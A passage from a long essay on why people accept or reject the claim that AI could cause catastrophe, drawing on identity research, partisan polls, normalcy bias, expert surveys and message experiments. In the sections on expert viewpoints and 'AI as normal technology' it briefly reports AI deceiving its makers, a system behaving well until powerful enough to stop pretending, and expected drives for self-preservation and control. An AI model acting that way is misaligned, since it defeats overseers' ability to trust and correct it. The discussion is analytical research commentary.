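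Some studies have addressed the objection directly. In a study of 113 people about recycling food waste, self-identity and perceived importance were distinct, and self-identity still improved the prediction. Sparks and Guthrie, in *Self-identity and the theory of planned behaviour*, surveyed 235 British people about eating less animal fat and found that seeing oneself as a health-conscious consumer predicted the intention to do so independently of the theory's other factors. But people may come to see themselves as recyclers because they recycle, and a survey that measures everything at once can't rule that out.

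None of this research concerns AI, and nobody seems to have measured self-identity alongside the catastrophic AI risk claim. If the results carry over, they should apply best to stating the claim to others and acting on it, because people can intend to do those things. Ruth can't decide to find extinction likely in the way she can decide to go on a march.

Snippe and colleagues suggest that a trait guides someone's behaviour to the extent that it is central to her self-image and relevant to that behaviour. Being level-headed is central to Ruth's self-image. Whether it stops her worrying about AI depends on whether she thinks level-headed people dismiss unlikely disasters or take precautions against them. Anyone hoping to persuade her could therefore point out that her job involves checking for errors that probably aren't there, without trying to change her self-image.

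### Keeping one's standing in a group

Ruth could think of herself as level-headed even if nobody else in town were, but being a Democrat or a member of a bookkeepers' association means belonging to a group. Terry, Hogg and White (1999), in *The Theory of Planned Behaviour*, measured both kinds of identity among 143 residents in a study of household recycling. Seeing oneself as a recycler and identifying with a group were separate, and each had its own effect on intentions. The group's norms mattered mainly to people who identified strongly with it. By analogy, hearing that other bookkeepers worry about AI should influence Ruth only if she feels some attachment to bookkeepers.

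Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group that matters to them. He calls this identity-protective cognition. One voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy, but he can lose friends over it, so he has more reason to agree with them than to form an accurate view.

In the best-known test, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*) showed Americans the results of an imaginary study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the other patients, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the users did worse.

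In another version, the same figures described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Now liberals and conservatives tended to reach whichever conclusion suited their side. The gap was widest among the people best with numbers, which suggested that they were using their skill to defend their group's position.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, list five later studies that did not find the effect. One is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers committed to a method in advance. Kahan answered an earlier failure by arguing that the attempts differed from his in design and used too few people. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, accepts that those attempts may have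 been too noisy to show much. That defence is harder to make now, because Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also cite a 2023 study that took such complaints into account and still did not find the effect.

Even a successful replication would leave the motive unclear, because someone who has read a lot about gun control has reason to double-check a surprising result, whatever her friends think. The failed replications show only that being good with numbers may not make people more partisan. People could still be influenced by their groups.

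Identity-protective cognition can influence views on AI catastrophe only if some group treats a particular view as a sign of membership. American political parties are the obvious candidates, and pollsters have often compared their supporters.

### Democrats, Republicans and AI

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Laidlaw (2026), in Blaze News' *Most think AI could do this to humanity*. Harris voters were more likely to choose "significant", the next risk level down (26%, compared with 17% of Trump voters). In total, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. That 11-point gap is not much smaller than the 14-point gap on whether to pause AI development. TPM's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* concludes from the same poll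 that there is little difference between the parties, which is true of the highest risk level but not of the share who saw at least a moderate risk.

In other surveys, the gap between the parties depends on the question. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey from October 2025, which Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a small gap on whether AI would harm the country and a large one on regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Democrats were much more likely to say it was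 developing too fast.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Blaze News, September 2026 | 17% | 17% |
| At least a moderate risk that it will | Blaze News, September 2026 | 72% | 61% |
| Pause AI development | Blaze News, September 2026 | 58% | 44% |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% |
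| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | about three-quarters | about half |

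Republicans as a group viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did, but were more worried about an AI takeover, a risk close to catastrophe. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll from around the start of March 2026 in which 52% of voters were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58% among Republicans, 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% among very conservative voters. These differences are only just large enough to take seriously in a sample of 1,004. In April, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 53% of Republicans and 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

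Which party's supporters worry more about AI catastrophe depends on the question. One party should be consistently more worried if people were adopting their party's view, so this suggests that neither party has a settled position yet. The gaps are widest on regulation and the pace of development, where people can draw on their existing views of government and business. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may also influence his supporters, though the polls don't show whether they are following him or already agreed.

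That could change. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and sorted people into four types by their answers. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers retrain. The types matched existing political preferences, so the researchers expect the parties to make AI part of their current disputes rather than divide along new lines.

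Their survey was about the economy, not extinction, and was conducted only once. The Annenberg figures show no sign that the parties moved apart in the first half of 2026. Between the spring and summer surveys, the gap between them narrowed from 24 points to 22 on regulation and from 18 to 15 on data centres, as opposition rose in both parties. There was some divergence over a longer period. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters very or extremely worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years to December 2025, with larger rises of ten points among Democrats and thirteen among liberals.

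If one party took up the danger of AI as a cause, some of the other party's supporters might start to doubt that the danger was real. In October 2026, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so Ruth could still agree with the claim without seeming to take a side.

### What demographics leave unexplained

Other differences between groups are also modest. For *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about sixteen possible AI problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence. He averaged each person's answers and tried to predict the average from twelve characteristics, including age, sex, education, income, religion, politics and knowledge of AI. Together they explained 8% of the variance. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and both effects were small.

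The true figure may be lower than 8%, because twelve random characteristics would explain about 3% on average in a sample of 403 people. The three questions on political leaning also overlapped, which makes it harder to detect an effect of any one of them. But the simpler comparisons gave similar results. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and about bias and discrimination, and conservatism had no notable link with the other fourteen concerns. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth of the sixteen concerns. Concern about it had a notable link only with spirituality, which accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

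Travis M. concludes that concern about AI is shared across demographic groups, and for these groups he is probably right. Most Americans therefore probably don't see worry about AI as something only the other party, or only young people, would feel. But he did not measure self-identity, and demographics are a poor substitute for it. Two female bookkeepers of the same age, income and party would look identical in demographic data, even if one prides herself on staying calm and the other on spotting trouble early.

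The other 92% of the variance isn't a measure of self-identity either, because it includes temperament, experience, what people happened to have read that week and carelessness in filling in the form. People who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. Some of them may see themselves as cautious people, while others may just favour one end of the scale.

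Researchers could find out by adding a few questions to a survey like this one. They could ask respondents how well "someone who takes AI risk seriously" describes them, what they think about the danger, what their friends think, and how strongly they identify with a party. If the first answer still predicted who would mention the danger to a friend after researchers controlled for the other answers, self-identity would have a role of its own.

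### Whether the worry seems to belong to a subculture

Many prominent people who warn of extinction are men with technical backgrounds. Some observers suspect that this puts others off, because a woman who works in a school, for example, sees nobody like herself among them and concludes that the worry isn't for people like her. In an online discussion of AI polling, a survey researcher replied that the evidence seems to contradict this, since women in several surveys were more supportive than men of regulating and pausing AI, and more inclined to expect harm from it.

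More recent surveys also found greater concern among groups that don't fit the stereotype of a well-paid software engineer. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, women were more likely than men to favour developing AI slowly. The people most worried about AI taking control of humans included conservatives, Hispanic voters and those in households earning less than $50,000 a year.

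Age fits the self-identity explanation better. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. But young people also expect to spend longer in a job market with AI, and they were especially pessimistic about jobs, so their views needn't come from adopting other people's worries about extinction.

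The survey results disprove the claim that women don't worry about AI because the people giving the warnings are men, but they don't show that the messengers make no difference. Women have long expressed more concern than men about many technologies, including nuclear power, so they might worry even more about AI if the warnings came from people they found familiar. The survey questions are also mostly about AI in general, so a woman who reports concern may fear deepfakes but still regard extinction as a preoccupation of men in software.

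The stereotype could also keep people quiet without changing their minds. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe a typical believer in AI catastrophe, rate how similar they are to that person, and say whether they agree with the claim and how comfortable they would be repeating it at work. If the stereotype only silences people, those who feel less similar to the typical believer should be less comfortable repeating the claim but no less likely to agree with it.

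### "Doomer" and other labels

People who expect an AI catastrophe are sometimes called "doomers", and people who want AI to advance quickly are sometimes called "accelerationists". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives both as examples of the name-calling that has made online debate about the risk more tribal.

A label makes an opinion a sign of what kind of person someone is. Ruth told the pollster that extinction was "somewhat likely", which committed her to very little. If that answer made her a doomer, she would have to reconcile it with being level-headed, and she might find it easier to change her answer. Snippe and colleagues point out that many habits have no corresponding social role. People who always take milk in their tea may feel that this is part of who they are, but there is no common name for them. The only well-known name for people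 who worry about AI describes those with extreme worry, so a moderately worried person has no flattering label to adopt.

"Doomer" also lumps together people who disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Someone who puts it at 10% may get the same label, though she thinks humanity will very probably survive.

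The label might also help some people. Those who embrace it may become more committed, much as people who see themselves as health-conscious are more likely to plan a healthy diet. Ruth could also say "I'm a bit of a doomer about this" to admit that she may sound odd before anyone else points it out. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these effects. A simple experiment would attribute the same warning to "doomers" for half the participants and to "people concerned about AI" for the rest, then ask everyone whether they agree and whether they would say so publicly.

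### Two viewpoints among experts

Experts have professional identities too, which may affect whether they judge the claim on its merits. Field asked 111 people with research or work experience in AI, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about its dangers. Their answers tended to cluster into two viewpoints. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risk. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

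Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views by believing that the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest.

Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less concerned. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

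The evidence for that is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the view that people overstate the risks. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and the survey included some safety researchers who do so for work. Field also had participants read one of four articles, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story about AI. Their views hardly changed, though the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed took part, and he acknowledges that those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

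The clusters don't prove that experts are protecting an identity. Anyone who believes that AI is a tool with an off switch has good reason to think people exaggerate the risk, whatever their colleagues think. The evidence would be stronger if experts in each camp also agreed with one another about things that don't follow from their view of AI. Field examined one such belief, that some AI systems might deserve moral concern for their own sake, and reports that it had little connection with the other beliefs. However, the few safety researchers in the sample agreed with it more than the other participants did.

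Field also draws on AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about far more advanced systems. An expert who is proud of being an engineer may feel the second approach is beneath her. One participant objected to an article's forecasts by writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The participant had a serious objection, that a trend on a graph may not continue, but the wording made believing the forecast a sign of an unscientific mind.

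## When a worry seems normal and when it seems strange

The survey participant who appealed to "a scientific brain" objected that a sensible person wouldn't believe the forecast, and gave no estimate of how many people did. Ruth reacts similarly to extinction. It seems to her a strange thing for a bookkeeper to lie awake over, however many people do. Fear of ridicule can silence someone who is already worried, but if a worry seems strange, a person may never start to feel it, even in private.

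### Between the average and the ideal

Perceived normality is the sense that a worry is an ordinary one for a sensible person to have. In *Normality* (2016), Bear and Knobe found that when people call something normal, they are judging how good it is as well as how common it is.

In one study, 92 people answered questions online about 20 everyday quantities. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. For hours of television watched in a day, the guessed average was four, the ideal was a little over two, and the normal amount was about three. For lies told in a week, the guessed average was 24, the ideal was about 3, and the normal number was about 8. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 items, about twice as many as chance would produce. The ideal didn't always matter, though. People thought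 a doctor would normally run about 18 minutes late, the same as the guessed average, although the ideal was four.

To test whether the ideal influences what people consider normal, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. The researchers varied the typical length and the best length separately. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both lengths influenced what they chose, though together they explained only 15% of the variation in the answers. Other participants had to show an average stagnar, and their answers did not shift towards the best length, so people hadn't simply misremembered what was typical.

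None of this research was about AI, and most of it was about quantities rather than beliefs. The closest case is a study by Wysocki that Bear and Knobe describe, in which people read about a college student with strong political opinions. Participants rated these opinions as more normal when they thought them more common and better.

If this carries over to AI, two people could agree that half the country worries about extinction but disagree about whether the worry is normal, because one thinks it prudent and the other thinks it morbid. Perceived normality would then differ from a descriptive norm, which concerns only how many people share the worry. It would also differ from an injunctive norm, because it is the person's own judgment and not a guess at other people's. Belief could also influence perceived normality, since someone who becomes convinced of the danger will probably think better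 of people who worry about it and so find the worry more normal. A survey finding that believers rate the worry as more normal than sceptics do therefore wouldn't show that seeing it as normal led them to believe.

In the Gulf News opinion article *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe argue that what becomes typical also comes to seem normal, and therefore less bad. Their example is Donald Trump's behaviour as president. The experiments in *Normality* tested how people judge what is normal, but not whether they become more tolerant of what they consider normal. If Bear and Knobe are right, hearing often about the worry that AI could be catastrophic would make it seem less strange, but frequent reports of AI systems misbehaving would make the misbehaviour seem less alarming.

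### Three things people call normal

People call a belief "normal" when it is common or when it is respectable, and they call the world "normal" when it goes on as before. A belief can be common without being respectable. For example, many people read their horoscopes but wouldn't mention it in a job interview. Worrying about a solar storm knocking out the power grid is uncommon but respectable, and people wouldn't laugh at an engineer who did.

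A worry can also seem strange because daily life hasn't changed, regardless of what other people think. Ruth's firm sends out plumbers and invoices every week, and she expects next year to be much the same. She could learn that most of her colleagues worry about AI, and respect them for it, and still find extinction impossible to believe because nothing around her has changed. Hearing that Nobel laureates share the worry might make it more respectable to her, but she still wouldn't see how an ordinary week could turn into a catastrophe.

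### What people said when they rejected the extinction statement

If many people reject the catastrophic AI risk claim because it seems strange, some of them should say so when asked why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) surveyed 1,101 Americans recruited on Prolific about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Respondents briefly explained their answers in their own words.

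The researchers analysed the answers of the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and another checked the sorting and coded the answers again. An answer could count under more than one theme.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | Typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war and climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI needs watching, but it won't wipe us out |
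| Not yet | 21.6% | Any such danger is decades away |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, so it does what they want |
| Benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace AI |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | People have watched too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body to do harm with |

Only about ten people dismissed the fear as science fiction, while more than 120 said other problems mattered more. This is evidence against the idea that most people who reject the statement find it ridiculous. Many of them seemed to consider AI a legitimate worry that was ranked too high.

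This is probably partly because the statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which gives people a comparison to object to. Someone who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad" was disagreeing about how it ranks against other risks and might still support action on it. If the statement had said only that AI could cause extinction, fewer people would have mentioned other priorities, and more might have called the idea absurd.

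The researchers also coded only what people explicitly wrote. One person quoted under "control" dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis", and another called the risk "really far-fetched". Both seem to have found the claim outlandish, though neither mentioned films. The 2.9% is therefore better read as a minimum.

People may also not know why they disagree. Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalisations, which people produce afterwards to explain a reaction they already had. This matters particularly here because "other problems are more urgent" is a more respectable thing to write than "this sounds weird". But the same warning applies to every theme in the table, so it isn't a reason to think that strangeness was the main cause.

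The answers better fit another sense of "normal", the expectation that the world will go on as before. About one in five said that AI wasn't a threat yet. One respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Those uneventful years are some evidence, but more about the AI of that period than about future AI. Rethink Priorities notes that many people thought nobody needs to worry about AI now because it can't cause extinction today. They may have assumed, without saying so, that there would be time to respond later.

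The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers didn't weight it to match the population. Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43% versus 28%), and many comments on that theme were about climate change. All the answers date from 2023, so "not yet" answers may have become less common since AI agents began breaking into companies.

### Normalcy bias and the 80% figure

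Psychologists and emergency planners use the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to assume that things will go on as before and to disbelieve or play down warnings of a disaster. Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show it when disaster strikes. If that were true, normalcy bias would explain most of the calm about AI.

The figure is poorly supported. One source that people cite for it, Gizmodo's short 2013 article *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, instead gives "about 70%". According to the article, 10–15% of people panic and another 10–15% act appropriately. It ends with a list of four publications but doesn't link the numbers to any of them. One of the four is an article in *Time*, which is reportedly also the source of the claim that at least 70% of survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 spoke to others before leaving. If Gizmodo's 70% came from there, which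 is only a guess, it counted people who talked first, and many of them may have known that they were in danger.

The 80% may instead come from John Leach, who studied why so many people died when a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A post on SurvivalBlog, a website for people preparing for disasters, summarises his "10-80-10" theory second-hand from a popular book. In this account, roughly 10% of people stay calm and think clearly in a crisis, while the majority are so stunned that they act almost mechanically. But being stunned on a sinking ship is different from disbelieving a warning, and some disaster researchers consider the helpless, dazed survivor a myth. Neither the 70% nor the 80% comes with a study that counted how many people disbelieved a warning, so neither can be used as a measurement.

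People sometimes carry on as usual in the face of danger. Gizmodo reports that after two planes collided at Tenerife in 1977, uninjured passengers stayed in their seats while the fire approached. People in emergencies typically ask around four other people what is going on before acting, even if someone has already told them to leave. Gizmodo suggests that they are hoping to hear that everything is fine, but notes that asking around is a sensible response to most odd noises.

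These cases are a poor guide to AI, partly because they unfolded over minutes or days, whereas warnings about AI have gone on for years. More importantly, we can call the passengers at Tenerife biased because we know the plane was on fire. Anyone who says that sceptics about AI catastrophe suffer from normalcy bias has assumed that the catastrophe is coming, which the sceptics dispute. A sceptic could just as easily accuse the worriers of treating every small irregularity as a sign of doom. Neither accusation settles whether a sense of normality is a good guide to the truth.

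One explanation in the Gizmodo article may still be useful. People who don't know how to deal with a situation often don't begin to deal with it, which is why airlines point out the exits. Nobody has told Ruth how to escape an AI catastrophe. She might take the danger more seriously if she saw something a bookkeeper could do about it.

### Living with a chatbot

Ruth uses a chatbot to write letters about late invoices. Using it could make an AI catastrophe seem less plausible to her, because a program that mixes up two customers' names doesn't seem capable of taking over the world. It could also make a catastrophe seem more plausible, because five years ago she wouldn't have believed a program could write the letters at all.

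Some people draw large conclusions about the future of AI from true observations about everyday tools. In 2023, one of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, so the danger couldn't be close. Another thought AI's tendency to make things up would probably keep it from ever being able to cause extinction. A third argued that companies can clearly control what AI does because they have filtered out illegal and sexual content.

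Disappointment with a product can have the same effect on people who follow AI closely. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, interest surged in an essay arguing that AI will change society slowly. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the essay's writers, suggests that some readers had changed their minds because the model disappointed them. It calls this a mistake, since one product release is weak evidence of where AI is heading.

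People who use AI more tend to worry about it less, but most of the figures are about AI in general. Annenberg found that frequent users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Similarly, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, and far more likely to make a career of it, so these gaps don't show that using AI makes people less worried.

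There is less evidence about worry over extinction itself. YouGov recorded a fall in concern up to late 2024, which would fit the idea that familiarity reassures people. But concern rose again in 2025, when people were presumably no less familiar with chatbots. Either the reassurance wore off or other events outweighed it.

Following the same people over time would be more informative. Annenberg's two rounds of interviews would let researchers compare people who started using AI between the rounds with people who didn't. The researchers would have to add a question about extinction, because someone could come to like a chatbot without changing their mind about what future AI systems might do, and may not think of the two as the same kind of thing.

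### "AI as normal technology"

The essay that attracted those disappointed readers is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to describe AI, not the people who worry about it. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be a major one.

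Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventions take effect slowly, because it takes time for researchers to develop a new method, companies to turn it into products, people to learn to use the products, and organisations to rearrange their work around them. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, so the slow stages give society many chances to prevent harm, even if the methods improve quickly.

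Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to do it. They argue that a system would have to work reliably on smaller tasks long before anyone gave it that much power. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Critics can reply that a clever system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve. Much of the disagreement is about whether people could still detect deception by a system far more capable than they are.

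They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research might settle the matter. Astronomers faced a similar case in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements could show which. A worry can be speculative in this sense without being silly, and the 2% chance was reason enough for astronomers to keep measuring.

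A person could agree with all of this and still think that people who fear extinction are sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes the rapid arrival of superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology" is easily heard as "nothing to see here", a reading Narayanan and Kapoor reject in their newsletter. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, predicted that the phrase "normal technology" would be misinterpreted, though constructively.

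People can also accept half of the argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to a critic who thinks the economic effects of AI look normal so far but its risks do not. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter that this position is coherent, because their arguments for slow economic change are largely separate from their arguments for safety. For example, a dangerous system in a laboratory would be no safer if banks took twenty years to adopt AI.

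*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's success to people wanting it to be true. The post's author admits to feeling the same way. This may well be right about some readers, but like the charge of normalcy bias, it explains why people might believe something without showing that they are wrong.

### The 3% of researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think most AI researchers also see AI as a normal technology. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 complete responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk, such as human extinction or AI taking over, while 5.1% named hype. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%),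 followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

The study is large, and it shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry about AI. It doesn't show how many of them think AI could cause extinction. Suppose 100 researchers each believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with misinformation. If they all worry most about the most likely harm, all 100 will name misinformation. The survey would then report that 0% were most worried about existential risk, even though all of them believed AI could cause extinction.

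The 3.4% also depends on how the team grouped the answers. The coders counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, along with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, since one answer could count under several headings and many of these people may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Nearly 25% mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse, which still ranks higher, but the gap is smaller than when existential risk is counted alone. Some who named malicious use may also have been thinking of weapons that could kill millions.

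In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam coded most of the responses by hand and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". That answer still goes too far, because the survey asked respondents only for their greatest concern.

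The answers probably don't show that researchers view AI as normal technology, either. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the survey didn't define the term. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% of them did, compared with 1% of the others.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers for asking people to put a probability on extinction, as if they had special knowledge of the future. They have a point, since expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. But a question about probability measures whether people think extinction is possible, and a question about their greatest worry can't. If Ruth reads that only 3% of AI researchers call extinction their greatest worry, she may conclude that the other 97% think it is nonsense,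 and that the worry is even stranger than she thought. Yet most of the experts in Field's much smaller survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

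## What experiments on messages and messengers found

Ruth's response to the claim about extinction may depend on which article she reads and whom it quotes. Researchers can test this by giving people different messages and comparing their answers. Several such experiments are about AI itself, so we don't have to extrapolate from experiments on climate change. But most of them varied what a message said about AI rather than what it said about other people's beliefs, so they are better evidence about persuasion than about social norms.

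### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain).

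Three groups of participants saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about present harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up by one answer. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for that difference.

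The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of the harms' impact by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment found no drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though their article's title makes a slightly stronger claim.

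*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, says the headlines amplified people's fears. However, the clearest effect was on answers to a question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which measures agreement with the catastrophic AI risk claim rather than worry about it.

Longer texts can change people's views too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether readers' views change when an article describes AI as though it were a person, for example by mentioning how a model "thinks". This made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session, they gave another group of 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms,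 including a comparison of AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. This group's views shifted substantially.

Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, so their result applies to people who read the articles closely. Most people skim the news and may be less affected. The participants also answered straight after reading, so the study could not measure whether their new views lasted.

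### Fear, hope and individual victims

A master's student at Oxford tested whether the emotional tone of a warning matters. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about catastrophic AI risk. All three articles described people misusing powerful AI or losing control of it. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

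The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

Other kinds of acceptance followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, apparently because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work, but the difference between it and the other two could be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start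 a conversation about them in the next six months.

That last result concerns willingness to voice the claim to others, which the other experiments mostly did not measure, although saying one will start a conversation is easier than starting it. The student acknowledged testing too many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so readers may have been responding to some other difference between the articles.

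*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* compared stories about one victim with statistics about the scale of a problem. In its sample of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, every story raised concern about AI risks, but the stories about individuals raised it more. This may put warnings about extinction at a disadvantage, because a journalist can interview the family of someone harmed by a chatbot but can only imagine the victims of a future catastrophe.

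### Which messages people say would make them act

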